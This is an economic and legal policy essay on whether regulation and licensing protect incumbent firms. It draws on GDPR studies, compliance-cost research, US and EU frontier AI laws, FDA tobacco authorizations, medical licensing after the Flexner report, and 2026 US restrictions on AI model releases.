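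With a threshold of $500 million, the same company would earn about $50 million just below the threshold and would recover the cost of compliance by the time it reached $520 million. An exemption therefore does little damage to growth if the threshold is high compared with that cost. Low thresholds seem to cause real problems. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) cites several studies, especially from Europe, that found too many firms below an efficient size and too few mid-sized ones.

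### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is probably the best-studied recent example. The European Union adopted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on May 25, 2018. It restricts what companies may do with personal data and gives people the right to see, correct and erase data about themselves. Fines can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger.

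Most websites rely on outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors or host video, and these vendors often receive visitors' personal data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020), in *Privacy & market concentration*, followed more than 27,000 popular websites through 2018. They visited each site repeatedly through a connection that made them appear to be in France, and recorded which vendors' domains the browser contacted.

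In the week after enforcement began, the sites used 15 percent fewer vendors. Since they were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 percent. Vendors owned by Google and Facebook accounted for most of the increase.

Fixed costs probably weren't the main reason. Regulators can fine a website for sharing data with a vendor unlawfully, so a cautious site owner will keep the vendors with the best products or the most dependable compliance. A small vendor could have paid for full compliance and still lost customers. Johnson and colleagues also found that the increase didn't depend on whether a site asked its visitors for consent, which suggests that site owners, not visitors, caused it.

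According to the published version of the study, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, the overall changes in vendor use and concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, but they persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely. One explanation is that site owners stopped worrying about fines. Regulators imposed none over website vendors in 2018, and 21 of 30 national data protection authorities later reported that they lacked the staff, money or technical resources they needed. Sites in countries with a reputation for strict regulators were slower to bring vendors back. But vendors were also offering new and cheaper services at the same time, so sites might have added more of them anyway, which makes the first-week figures more reliable than the later ones.

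If weak enforcement explains the recovery, privacy advocates have little reason to welcome it. Using fewer vendors reduced the data that sites shared but also made the market more concentrated, and the privacy gain disappeared when the sites brought their vendors back.

### The missing apps

Janßen and colleagues reported much larger effects on mobile apps. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. The number of available apps was 2.8 million at the end of 2017 and fell by about a third within a year. Roughly 100,000 apps disappeared each quarter before the law took effect, and 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when it did. The number of new apps fell by 47 percent.

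The apps that left had few users and accounted for about 3 percent of the market. The missing new apps matter more. Relative to the number of Android users, groups of apps launched after the law were used 45 percent less in total than earlier groups. The number of launches fell by almost the same proportion, which suggests that the apps developers didn't launch would have been about as popular, on average, as the ones they did. The researchers estimated that in the long run the law would reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third.

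In return, apps became somewhat less intrusive. The share of new apps asking for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to a phone's contacts or location, fell from about half to about 44 percent after the law, though part of that decline had begun earlier.

Two Oxford computer scientists, Kollnig and Binns (2022), soon argued in *Response* that the study had no control group and had left out Google's own removal of outdated and low-quality apps. The Play Store began to shrink in late March 2018, losing more than 116,000 apps in a single day, nearly two months before the law took effect. It lost another half a million during April, stayed level for a few weeks, and then shrank again. Apple's App Store, which had always removed old apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps after the law, and it had already been shrinking. They also noted that Europe produced less than 18 percent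 of the Play Store's revenue, which makes it odd that a European law would eliminate a third of the world's apps.

The missing control group is a serious problem, as the researchers acknowledge. They compared apps from EU developers with apps from six distant countries, including Japan, India and Russia. In the year after the law, 42 percent of the EU apps disappeared, as did between 38 and 50 percent of the apps from each of the other countries. They concluded that the law had affected developers everywhere, since it covers anyone with European users. The same numbers would also be consistent with Google removing apps from its store worldwide.

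Another of their findings has the same weakness. Apps that asked for sensitive permissions were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter as apps that didn't. Either a privacy law or Google's campaign against apps that collected sensitive data without publishing a privacy policy would have that effect. But Kollnig and Binns have no direct record of how many apps Google removed in 2018. They inferred the timing of the removals partly from the drop in the number of apps, which is what they were trying to explain. They repeated their criticism the next month in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, and thought that only data from Google could settle the question.

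Joel Waldfogel, one of the four researchers, responded in the Technology Policy Institute podcast *Joel Waldfogel on Privacy and Innovation* (2022). He agreed that Google had done some cleaning up but thought the departures were "not a big deal" because few people used those apps. He argued that the real harm was the fall in new apps, which had also happened on Apple's store. The study's figures support him on this last point, since launches fell by about half on both stores. The University of Cambridge seminar abstract *GDPR and the lost generation of innovative apps* also emphasizes new apps and gives a smaller estimate of the long-run fall in app use, 26 percent instead of 31.

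This reasonably answers the objection about Google's purge, but not the one about the missing control. Launches began to fall on both stores before May 2018, which could mean that developers saw the law coming or that the app market was maturing. They were also still falling long afterwards. Google's store gained about 100,000 new apps a quarter after the law but only about 60,000 a quarter in 2020, and it is hard to see why a law from 2018 would cause that later drop. Kesler's website, which lists his work up to 2025, still describes the study as a working paper. The claim that the GDPR removed a third of all apps is probably too strong, but the law probably did discourage some new ones. In the researchers' 2019 survey of 650 German developers, one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

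Neither result quite shows that the GDPR entrenched incumbents. The app study counted apps, not companies, and a halving of new apps needn't mean a halving of serious competitors. The website study found that Google and Facebook gained, but the gain lasted only months for most types of vendor.

### Do small firms pay more across the economy?

The GDPR is one unusually broad law, but Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic tried to measure what all regulation costs American firms of different sizes. They estimated the share of each firm's wage bill that pays for compliance work by scoring 19,636 job tasks on how closely each relates to regulation, then combining the scores with a government survey of about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. The average share was between 1.3 and 3.3 percent, depending on how broadly they defined compliance work.

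The share of wages spent on compliance rose with firm size up to around 500 employees, then fell. At its peak, the share was about 47 percent higher than at the smallest firms and 18 percent higher than at the largest. The largest firms therefore still spent about 25 percent more on compliance, relative to wages, than the smallest.

Trebbi and colleagues found support for two explanations of how compliance costs vary with firm size. The first is that many rules exempt small firms, so costs rise as firms outgrow the exemptions. The second is that very large firms can assign compliance to specialists and spread the fixed cost over more employees. They found no evidence that inspectors were more lenient with firms of a particular size.

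This makes mid-sized firms the main concern. A company with 500 employees is often the most credible threat to a market leader, but it has outgrown the exemptions and doesn't yet have a large compliance department. The study can't show how many firms regulation prevented from opening, because its wage data only cover firms that opened. It also leaves out the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up a compliance system, and fees for outside lawyers and consultants, whom small firms may rely on more.

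Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018), in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, tested more directly whether regulation had kept new firms from starting. New businesses made up 13.7 percent of American business establishments in 1980 but only 11.7 percent just before the 2008 recession, while federal regulation grew steadily. They used a database that counts words such as "must" and "prohibited" in federal regulations and estimates which industries each passage affects. If regulation were responsible, the start-up rate should have fallen most in the industries with the most rules. They found no significant relationship between the two, as start-ups had declined in both heavily and lightly regulated industries.

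The study's result concerns the net effect of all federal rules, and some rules help newcomers. For example, people may be more willing to try an unfamiliar restaurant if they know inspectors have checked its kitchen. If half of all rules helped new firms and half hurt them, the study would find no net effect even though each rule mattered. A count of restrictive words also doesn't show whether a requirement is cheap or ruinous, and the database leaves out state law.

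These studies don't contradict the GDPR research, because a single law can hit one market hard even if regulation as a whole has little effect on how many businesses open. But they make it difficult to argue that a new safety law will protect incumbents simply because it is a regulation. Anyone who claims that an AI law will protect incumbents needs to show which developers it covers and roughly how much those developers will have to spend to comply.

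### Which AI developers do the new laws cover?

Most laws on advanced AI use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which they apply. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations and calls models above it frontier models. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that some duties apply to everyone who trains such a model, but most apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. Large developers must also follow the risk plans they publish.

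New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, because she thought its obligations were broad and not specific enough. The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, adopt California's $500 million revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that they also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent.

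The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Developers can contest this presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Developers of designated or presumed systemic-risk models must evaluate them, test them with simulated attacks, and report serious incidents (summarized in Mehta 2026, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*).

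| Law | Compute threshold | Financial test | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in revenue for most duties | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, original | 10^26 operations | Over $100 million in computing costs | $10 million, then $30 million | Amended before it took effect |
| New York RAISE Act, final | 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in revenue for most duties | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
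| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | 10^25 operations | None | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025 |

Good estimates of what these laws cost to follow are scarce, but the revenue test limits how heavy the burden can be relative to revenue. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a compliance bill of $2 million would be 0.4 percent of revenue, and a bill of $10 million would be 2 percent. SB 53 would have to cost such a company $100 million a year to match the 20 percent burden on the small firm in the first example, which is implausible for a law that mostly requires it to write and publish plans and report incidents. For the same reason, companies have little incentive to stay below the threshold.

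If anything, the revenue test favors newcomers. A company that has raised billions of dollars from investors but sells almost nothing escapes most of the duties in both states, however capable its model. New York's original test would have covered such a company once it spent $100 million on computing. The revenue test is good for competition but worse for safety, because a model's dangers don't depend on its developer's sales.

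Europe's threshold of 10^25 operations is more likely to reach smaller developers than SB 53's threshold of 10^26. If a training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million, a run of 10^25 would cost about $10 million, and a $2 million compliance bill would add a fifth to that. As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies will cross any fixed compute threshold. SB 53 partly allows for this. According to a California Legislature analysis, the state's technology department will review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and recommend whether to update them. The legislature would still have to pass any changes.

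Mehta suggests tying a developer's duties to the capability of its systems and its overall footprint. He would base some of these duties on measurements over a recent period, so that they rise gradually and a developer gains less by staying just under a threshold. His proposal is for systems that developers use internally, but the idea would suit other AI laws too. This approach would be more complicated to administer than a revenue test, and regulators would have to defend their measurements.

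Differences between state laws add to compliance costs. A developer that must write different safety plans for California and New York pays much of the fixed cost twice. New York's amendments reduce this problem by copying California's definitions, but new differences could arise because the final act also gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). These two laws mostly don't cover startups. Supporters of a federal override of state AI laws often argue that startups suffer most from differences between them, which is a fair point about laws that do cover startups.

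### Would SB 1047 have crushed startups?

Opponents of AI regulation made the compliance-cost argument most prominently against SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. State senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, proposed the bill. It would have required developers of the largest models to follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state attorney general could have sued a developer whose violations caused serious harm.

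Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and Y Combinator, which funds very young companies, campaigned against the bill, arguing that it would hurt startups. Meta warned that it would endanger the open models that startups and small businesses rely on. Google and OpenAI also opposed it, mainly because they thought it would slow innovation or that regulation should come from the federal government.

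The claim that compliance costs favor large firms doesn't hold up for direct costs. In its final form, the bill covered only models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. A company that adapted someone else's covered model would have had to comply only if it spent more than $10 million on the training. Very few startups spend that much. For a startup with a $100 million training run, $2 million in compliance costs would add 2 percent.

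The critics had a better case against the first draft, which had no cost test and could also have covered later models that performed about as well as the largest ones of 2024. Their complaints probably helped get the $100 million test added, and industry objections can be useful in this way even when the people making them have money at stake.

Meta's argument is also harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on startups having to comply with the bill. Many startups build products on large companies' open-weight models. If Meta had feared being sued over what strangers did with its models, it might have stopped releasing them, and those startups would have had to pay for a competitor's model or use a weaker one. The final bill's shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled, which removed one obstacle to releasing weights. But developers would still have had to take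 reasonable care against catastrophic misuse, and nobody knew how courts would apply that duty to a model anyone could modify. Startups would have lost less if other developers, including Chinese ones outside California's practical reach, had kept releasing open models.

Newsom's explanation was almost the opposite of the startup argument. He objected that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

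Google, Meta and OpenAI, three of the companies the bill would supposedly have protected, opposed it, which also counts against the claim of entrenchment. Their opposition isn't conclusive evidence, since a company can oppose a rule that would hurt its rivals if the rule would hurt the company itself more. Among the other leading developers, Anthropic concluded after some amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and xAI's Elon Musk supported it. In Salop and Scheffman's terms, the bill would have raised the leading firms' costs and left most small firms' costs unchanged, which is the reverse of what a dominant firm wants.

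Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped most of what the industry had disliked. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes it as a step back from direct mandates toward transparency and reporting, and a California State Assembly analysis calls it "much narrower than its predecessor". Latham & Watkins adds that SB 53 doesn't make developers liable for the harm their models cause. Since the earlier bill had spared nearly all startups, most of this relief went to the largest developers.

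The same is true of the lower penalties in New York, because the original act applied only to large developers. A low fixed maximum also favors the largest of them. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that has just crossed the $500 million threshold, and 0.01 percent for one with $10 billion. Under the GDPR's formula, the larger company could owe $400 million.

When critics say a bill will crush startups, its advocates can offer to exempt startups or to fund their compliance with a fee on large developers. Critics who are worried about small firms should accept some version of that offer or explain, as Meta did, how the bill would still hurt those firms. If they instead ask for lower fines on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, they are probably not worried about small firms.

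## When does licensing protect the firms that already hold licenses?

A company that violates California's SB 53 can keep selling its model while it pays the fine, but under a licensing law, a company can't sell anything until an official approves. When officials must approve each product, not just the company, the requirement is called premarket authorization. Requiring approval before sale suits harms that can't be undone, but it also gives incumbents control over who may enter the market, which Stigler expected every powerful industry to seek.

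How much a licensing law protects existing firms depends mostly on what it costs to apply, how the law treats products already on sale, who writes the standard, and how much discretion the licensor has.

Suppose an application costs $10 million and approval would bring in $40 million in profit. Applying makes sense if the chance of approval is above 25 percent. If the decision takes three years and investors expect a return of 15 percent a year, the $40 million is worth only about $26 million today, so the chance has to be above 38 percent. An established company faces the same calculation, but it has income from other products while it waits. It can also apply for several products at once and survive a few refusals, whereas one refusal may put a startup out of business.

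Grandfathering exempts products or firms that existed before a rule from requirements that newcomers must meet. Lawmakers use it to avoid the chaos of pulling existing products from sale overnight, and to avoid much stronger opposition to the bill from the makers of those products. But it spares incumbents the application cost for everything they already sell, and it does little for safety if the old products are the dangerous ones.

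Someone also has to decide what applicants must prove, and the people who know most about a product usually work for a company that makes it. Even if they are honest, they may write a standard that their own products already meet.

Officials can respond to dangers that nobody foresaw if they may refuse a license whenever approval seems unwise, rather than having to approve anyone who satisfies a published checklist. That discretion is valuable with a new technology, but it leaves applicants unable to estimate their chances and gives an advantage to those who know the officials.

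### A tobacco law that Philip Morris supported

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over cigarettes. Cigarette makers had fought FDA regulation in the Supreme Court and won in March 2000, but Philip Morris, the largest of them, had begun to seek it the month before. Its lobbyists helped write bills, as Barker recounts in *Thank You for Regulating*, a law student's comment from 2009. They also publicly criticized two early bills while privately gathering support for them, so that the company wouldn't seem to be dictating terms to Congress.

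Smaller cigarette companies opposed the legislation, which some called the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Oneindia (2007) quoted an analyst who thought Reynolds American didn't want to be stuck with a 10 percent market share for its Camel brand. Philip Morris had 50.4 percent of the American cigarette market in late 2008, according to the Washington Examiner opinion column *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat 'tobacco industry'*. A company in that position gains from almost any rule that keeps market shares where they are. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), who criticized the law in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, thought even a perfect public health law would have helped Philip Morris for this reason.

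The most important protection for existing products is a cutoff date. The statute, reproduced in FDA's *Section 910 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, defines a tobacco product as "new" if it was not on sale in the United States as of February 15, 2007, or if its maker has changed it in any way since. Older, unchanged products need no authorization. Lawmakers reintroduced the bill on that date, according to *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products* (Redhead and Burrows, 2007). A cutoff of this kind stops companies from rushing products into shops while Congress debates.

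A company with a new product has three ways to get it approved:

- It can file a premarket tobacco product application, which must show that selling the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA has to consider the whole population, including how many smokers the product would help to quit and how many nonusers it would attract.
- It can show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one sold in 2007, because it has the same characteristics or because its differences raise no new questions of public health.
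- It can ask for an exemption if it has only added, removed or adjusted an additive in an existing product.

A new cigarette can reach the market if it is no worse than an old one, but a new kind of product needs the full application, even if it is much less dangerous than smoking, because there is no older product to compare it with.

E-cigarettes had barely reached the United States in early 2007, so nearly all of them counted as new when the FDA extended the law to them in August 2016. FDA's *Tobacco Products Marketing Orders* explains that makers of products already on sale by then had to apply by September 9, 2020, a court-imposed deadline. A Marlboro from 2007 can stay on sale indefinitely without an application, while an e-cigarette can't legally be sold without one. This advantage for cigarette makers was probably an accident, since the legislators who chose the 2007 date were thinking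 about cigarettes.

### Who holds the authorizations

In May, FDA (2026) listed 45 lawful e-cigarette products from five makers, counting each device, cartridge and nicotine strength separately. The agency authorized three products in the JUUL2 line in August, and its *CTP Newsroom* shows no further e-cigarette authorizations through October 30. The table below adds the makers' owners, which FDA doesn't name.

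| Maker | Owner | Authorized products |
|---|---|---|
| R.J. Reynolds Vapor (Vuse) | British American Tobacco | 16 |
| NJOY | Altria, parent of Philip Morris USA | 10 |
| Logic | Japan Tobacco | 8 |
| JUUL Labs | Private company; Altria gave up its stake in 2023 | 8 |
| Glas | Private company | 6 |

Cigarette companies thus own 34 of the 48 products. Large tobacco companies also own every nicotine pouch on the FDA's lists of authorizations (ZYN, on! and Velo). But Reynolds, which had fought the law, has gained the most in e-cigarettes. The Act seems to have protected cigarette makers as a group more than it protected the one that lobbied for it.

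Large companies have not been guaranteed FDA approval. The agency refused blu products from Fontem, a subsidiary of the large British tobacco company Imperial Brands, every year from 2022 to 2025. It also refused several of Reynolds's menthol products, and it rejected JUUL's first device in 2022 before approving it in 2025.

The high cost of applying could explain much of the table. JUUL's applications for its second device ran to tens of thousands of pages (Szeben 2026, *FDA authorizes Juul2 system*). The company filed them in 2023 and got a decision in August 2026, although the statute gives the FDA 180 days. Few small vape makers could pay for that much research and then wait three years.

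NJOY's history suggests that incumbents can also gain licenses by buying the companies that hold them. NJOY was independent when it won its first authorizations in 2022. Altria bought it the next year for $2.75 billion, and owed its former owners another $250 million when the FDA approved its menthol products in 2024, as Vaping360's *FDA Authorizes First Menthol Vapes* reported. The companies best able to buy a licensed firm are often those it was supposed to compete with. The $250 million also gives some idea of what a single approval is worth when few competitors have one.

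### What the FDA did with its discretion

"Appropriate for the protection of the public health" is a broad standard, and the FDA had to decide what evidence would meet it. For flavored e-cigarettes, the agency looked for strong evidence, such as randomized trials, that a flavored product helped adults quit smoking more than a tobacco-flavored one did. It rejected applicants that lacked such evidence. It refused more than 1.2 million flavored products, most of them presumably liquids from small companies that sold many flavors in many strengths.

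On August 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit threw out the FDA's denials of tobacco product applications from seven groups of companies. The court held that the FDA had applied a binding standard without first publishing it for comment, according to Keller and Heckman's *Fifth Circuit Vacates FDA PMTA Denials, Reinforces APA Limits on Informal Adjudication* (2026), written by the winning companies' lawyers. The court didn't rule that the standard was wrong or approve any product. A week later, Mealey's *9th Circuit Upholds FDA Ban Of E-Liquid Maker's Flavored Products* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit had accepted the same standard, so whether the FDA can use it remains unsettled.

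The FDA's discretion has also helped applicants, including a small one. In May 2026 the agency approved mango and blueberry pods from Glas, a Los Angeles company that Reuters' *FDA authorizes first fruit-flavored e-cigarettes in US amid political pressure* (2026) called "a small vape maker". The agency cited a device lock that keeps minors from using the product, and FDA officials hoped other companies would copy it. The Wall Street Journal reported the same day that President Trump had rebuked the FDA's commissioner for approving flavored products too slowly. Earlier that year, the Journal had reported that the commissioner was holding up the Glas products after the agency's scientists had cleared them (Pharmacy Times, 2026). Glas may have deserved its approval on the science, but its competitors can't easily tell whether better science or better political timing would help them.

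That month the agency also announced that it would generally not act against unauthorized e-cigarettes and pouches while it reviewed applications it had accepted and filed from their makers, which made a pending application something close to a temporary license. The Associated Press' *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026) reported that the policy followed months of complaints from industry lobbyists, and that some enforcement officials learned of it the night before. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, a leading supporter of the 2009 law, called the policy "a gift to Big Tobacco" in *New FDA Guidance Gives the Tobacco Industry a Free Pass* (2026). Any company with an accepted application can use the policy, but it must first be able to afford to apply.

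### The health case for the law

Matthew Myers, who led the same campaign in 2007, knew that Philip Morris supported the bill but thought its support was irrelevant. He argued in *FDA legislation* that health groups should judge a bill by whether it would save lives, and 63 national health organizations had decided that this one would. At the time, no federal agency could require cigarette makers to change their products or even disclose what was in them. The bill would let the FDA cut nicotine to levels that don't cause addiction. It would also ban terms such as "light" and "low tar", strengthen warnings, and restrict marketing to children.

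Myers also answered the claim that Philip Morris had secured a law for its own benefit. Health groups had opposed the weaker bills that the company supported in 2001, and he thought that it had since moved toward the health groups' position. Every other tobacco company opposed the 2007 bill, and he took this as a sign that most of the industry expected the bill to hurt them. But rivals would also oppose a law that helped the market leader at their expense, so their opposition is weaker evidence than it seems.

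Glantz and colleagues objected to the terms of FDA regulation, not to regulation itself. The terms dated back to failed talks in 1997 to settle lawsuits against the tobacco industry. Congress barred the FDA from banning cigarettes or requiring them to be nicotine-free, left menthol out of its ban on flavored cigarettes, and gave tobacco manufacturers and growers three nonvoting seats on the scientific committee that advises the agency. Glantz and colleagues also thought the bill's supporters had settled too early. The supporters had negotiated the basic terms when Republicans seemed likely to control Washington for years, and didn't ask for more after the 2008 election.

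Another worry was that tobacco companies think further ahead than health advocates do. In 1970 advocates had worked with the companies to take cigarette advertising off television and radio. The companies moved their marketing elsewhere. Broadcasters no longer had to balance cigarette advertisements with free anti-smoking messages, so those messages disappeared, although they had influenced people more than the advertisements did.

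Later events partly support both sides. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that many people credit a crackdown that included the FDA's refusals with helping to reduce teenage vaping, though more than 1.4 million middle and high school students still use e-cigarettes. The FDA's power over nicotine has mattered less than Myers hoped. The agency proposed a nicotine limit in January 2025, but no final rule appears in its tobacco news through October 2026.

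The law has probably entrenched cigarette makers in the legal market for newer products. It is harder to say whether it backfired as a health measure, which depends on how many smokers would have switched to the products it kept off the legal market and how many teenagers would have started using them. These effects are even harder to measure because many unauthorized vapes are widely sold anyway. The 2007 cutoff is the easiest part of the law to criticize, because Congress could have required existing cigarettes to go through review in stages and still kept everything Myers wanted.

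### Doctors after the Flexner report

In 1910 the educator Abraham Flexner published a survey of the 155 medical schools in the United States and Canada for the Carnegie Foundation. Many admitted almost anyone who could pay, and taught without proper laboratories or patients. State boards increasingly refused to license graduates of schools that didn't meet the standards of the American Medical Association, whose members would face fewer competitors if schools closed. The number of American schools fell from about 160 in 1904 to 76 in 1930. This decline had begun before Flexner's survey, which accelerated it.

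Patients probably gained from licensing. The economists Marc Law and Sukkoo Kim studied its spread in this period in *Specialization and Regulation* (2005), looking at entry into the profession, doctors' earnings, death rates and malpractice. They concluded that licensing looked more like a response to patients' growing difficulty in judging doctors than an attempt to shut out competitors. Medicine had recently become much more effective, so a doctor's training mattered more to patients.

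Black Americans bore much of the harm. Five of the seven Black medical schools closed, leaving only Howard and Meharry, at a time when most other schools refused Black students. Kendall Campbell and colleagues estimated in a 2020 study in *JAMA Network Open* that the five would have trained between 27,773 and 35,315 more doctors by 2019. The estimate optimistically assumes that poor and mostly small schools would have survived and grown for a century. Even a fraction of that number would be a large loss to patients who had few other doctors willing to treat them.

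Stricter schooling requirements mostly applied to new doctors, so licensed doctors could keep practicing with their old training. States could have paid the weaker schools to meet the higher standards, but licensing boards had no money for that, and the profession had little reason to ask for it.

### The licensing proposals of 2023

AI licensing became a serious proposal in the spring of 2023. Sam Altman suggested it to the Senate in May, and within days Microsoft made a similar proposal to license highly capable models and the data centers that run them. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of advanced models.

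Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, made the most detailed argument in *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023). They thought frontier models were hard to regulate after release because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse, and copies spread quickly. They wanted government to help develop safety standards, require developers to register and report, and enforce the standards, possibly by requiring a license to develop or deploy the most capable models. They admitted that licensing could centralize power, and wanted to limit it to a small number of models.

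Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, stressed the danger much more in an essay that month. He expected licensing to limit the most powerful technology to the few organizations allowed to build it, which might abuse it or lose control of it themselves.

Anderljung and colleagues were right that the cost of applying would shut out few companies. A developer that can spend $100 million on a training run can usually afford an evaluation. Grandfathering also matters less in AI than in tobacco. People still buy cigarettes that were on sale in 2007, but a developer with an exemption for a two-year-old model would have little to sell. Licensing in AI is more likely to protect incumbents if they help write the standard, or if officials can approve the companies they know and keep the others waiting. Congress passed none of the 2023 proposals, which left most of those details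 for later.

### How the United States got a kind of licensing anyway

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. The Trump administration, which had come to office opposed to AI licensing, responded on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

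The president gave agencies 60 days to build a review process. The National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Developers and officials would choose those partners together. Participation was voluntary, and the president added that nothing in this part of the order authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

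The disclaimer limited the government less than it seemed to. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the president could not have created a licensing system without a statute authorizing it, and the order cited none. The disclaimer also applied only to its own section. Another section preserved agencies' existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power to control exports.

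The department used that power ten days later, on June 12, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't readily sort its customers by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites a report that officials had already asked the company to hold the models back, without success. The officials seem to have been alarmed by a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that might have given anyone Fable's hacking abilities. The models returned on July 1.

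Meanwhile OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. On June 26 it announced that, at the government's request, it would first release the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government toward a general release. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI its approval, as Adam Conner recounts in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

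The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. In mid-October, Conner still could not say which models it covered (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had noted in July that the order did not define "covered frontier model."

Conner calls the result a licensing system, and the description is fair. No law required OpenAI to wait, but the government had just taken a competitor's best models off the market. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that is usually friendlier to the technology industry than Conner's, reached the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026) and added that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

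### Who gained from the 2026 restrictions?

The leading developers did not gain at first. Anthropic's best models were unavailable for 19 days, and OpenAI waited 12 days between its limited release and the reported clearance. Developers with weaker models faced no restriction, much as SB 1047 would have exempted small developers.

Developers of open-weight models, which nobody can switch off remotely, seem to have gained a little. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026), citing the news agency AFP, reported that businesses were taking more interest in such models, including Chinese ones. Startups that had built products on the restricted models had an obvious reason to want an alternative. However, the report does not measure any change in sales.

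The framework could still entrench incumbents later, depending on how it develops. An article in Just Security, published before the June 12 order, noted that agencies were to design the framework "with AI developers" and that the president had mentioned no other group. It predicted that leading companies would use "trusted partner" status to borrow the government's authority and keep competitors out. A company that reached the frontier in 2027 would have to satisfy rules that its established competitors had helped write and that it might not be able to read. OpenAI could brief officials on its plans before launch because it already had a relationship with them.

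This prediction is reasonable, but by late 2026 nobody had identified a developer that stayed out of the market because it couldn't get clearance. The restrictions also give leading developers a reason to want published rules, since an unpredictable licensor can hurt them too. An OpenAI executive told Politico in June that the company would push for mandatory evaluations.

A more immediate danger is that the government will favor one leading company over another. The administration had been fighting Anthropic in court for months over its attempt to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Transformer wrote that it was hard to tell whether the June order reflected concern about safety or a wish to hurt a company the administration disliked. Conner accepts that another administration might have done the same, but he points out that a president could secretly delay one company's model while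 clearing a model from a competitor, perhaps one he had invested in. A published standard would make such favoritism easier to detect.

The executive branch benefited most clearly, because officials showed that they could delay a model's release without a statute, a published standard or a hearing.

### How one use of a power leads to the next

AI safety advocates had argued for years that government should be able to stop a dangerous release. In June it stopped one, though not in the way they had proposed. Knowing how one decision leads to another helps in judging whether such a step makes worse ones more likely. The law professor Eugene Volokh set out to explain this in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003).

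Volokh argues that someone who likes policy A but fears policy B has reason to oppose A if adopting it would make other people noticeably more likely to adopt B later, even if A doesn't logically imply B. He describes several ways A can lead to B, and they fit the events of 2026 to different degrees.

A first step can make the next one easier. Volokh's best-known example is gun registration, which would make it easier to confiscate guns because the government would know where they were. Executive Order 14409 works the same way. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it "voluntary in form" but lists what it builds, including the NSA's classified tests and a review before release. A later president who wanted compulsory licensing would already have the staff and procedures. These can't explain the June 12 order, because the agencies had had only ten days to start building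 them. The June 12 order did make the next restriction easier in a simpler way, since a request was then enough to restrict OpenAI.

Volokh also describes how weak enforcement creates demand for stronger measures. People who accept a mild rule may dislike seeing others ignore it, and support harsher enforcement than they would have chosen at the start. Something similar reportedly happened inside the government in June, when officials asked Anthropic to wait, the company went ahead, and the Commerce Department then compelled it. The voluntary framework will face the same pressure whenever a developer declines to take part.

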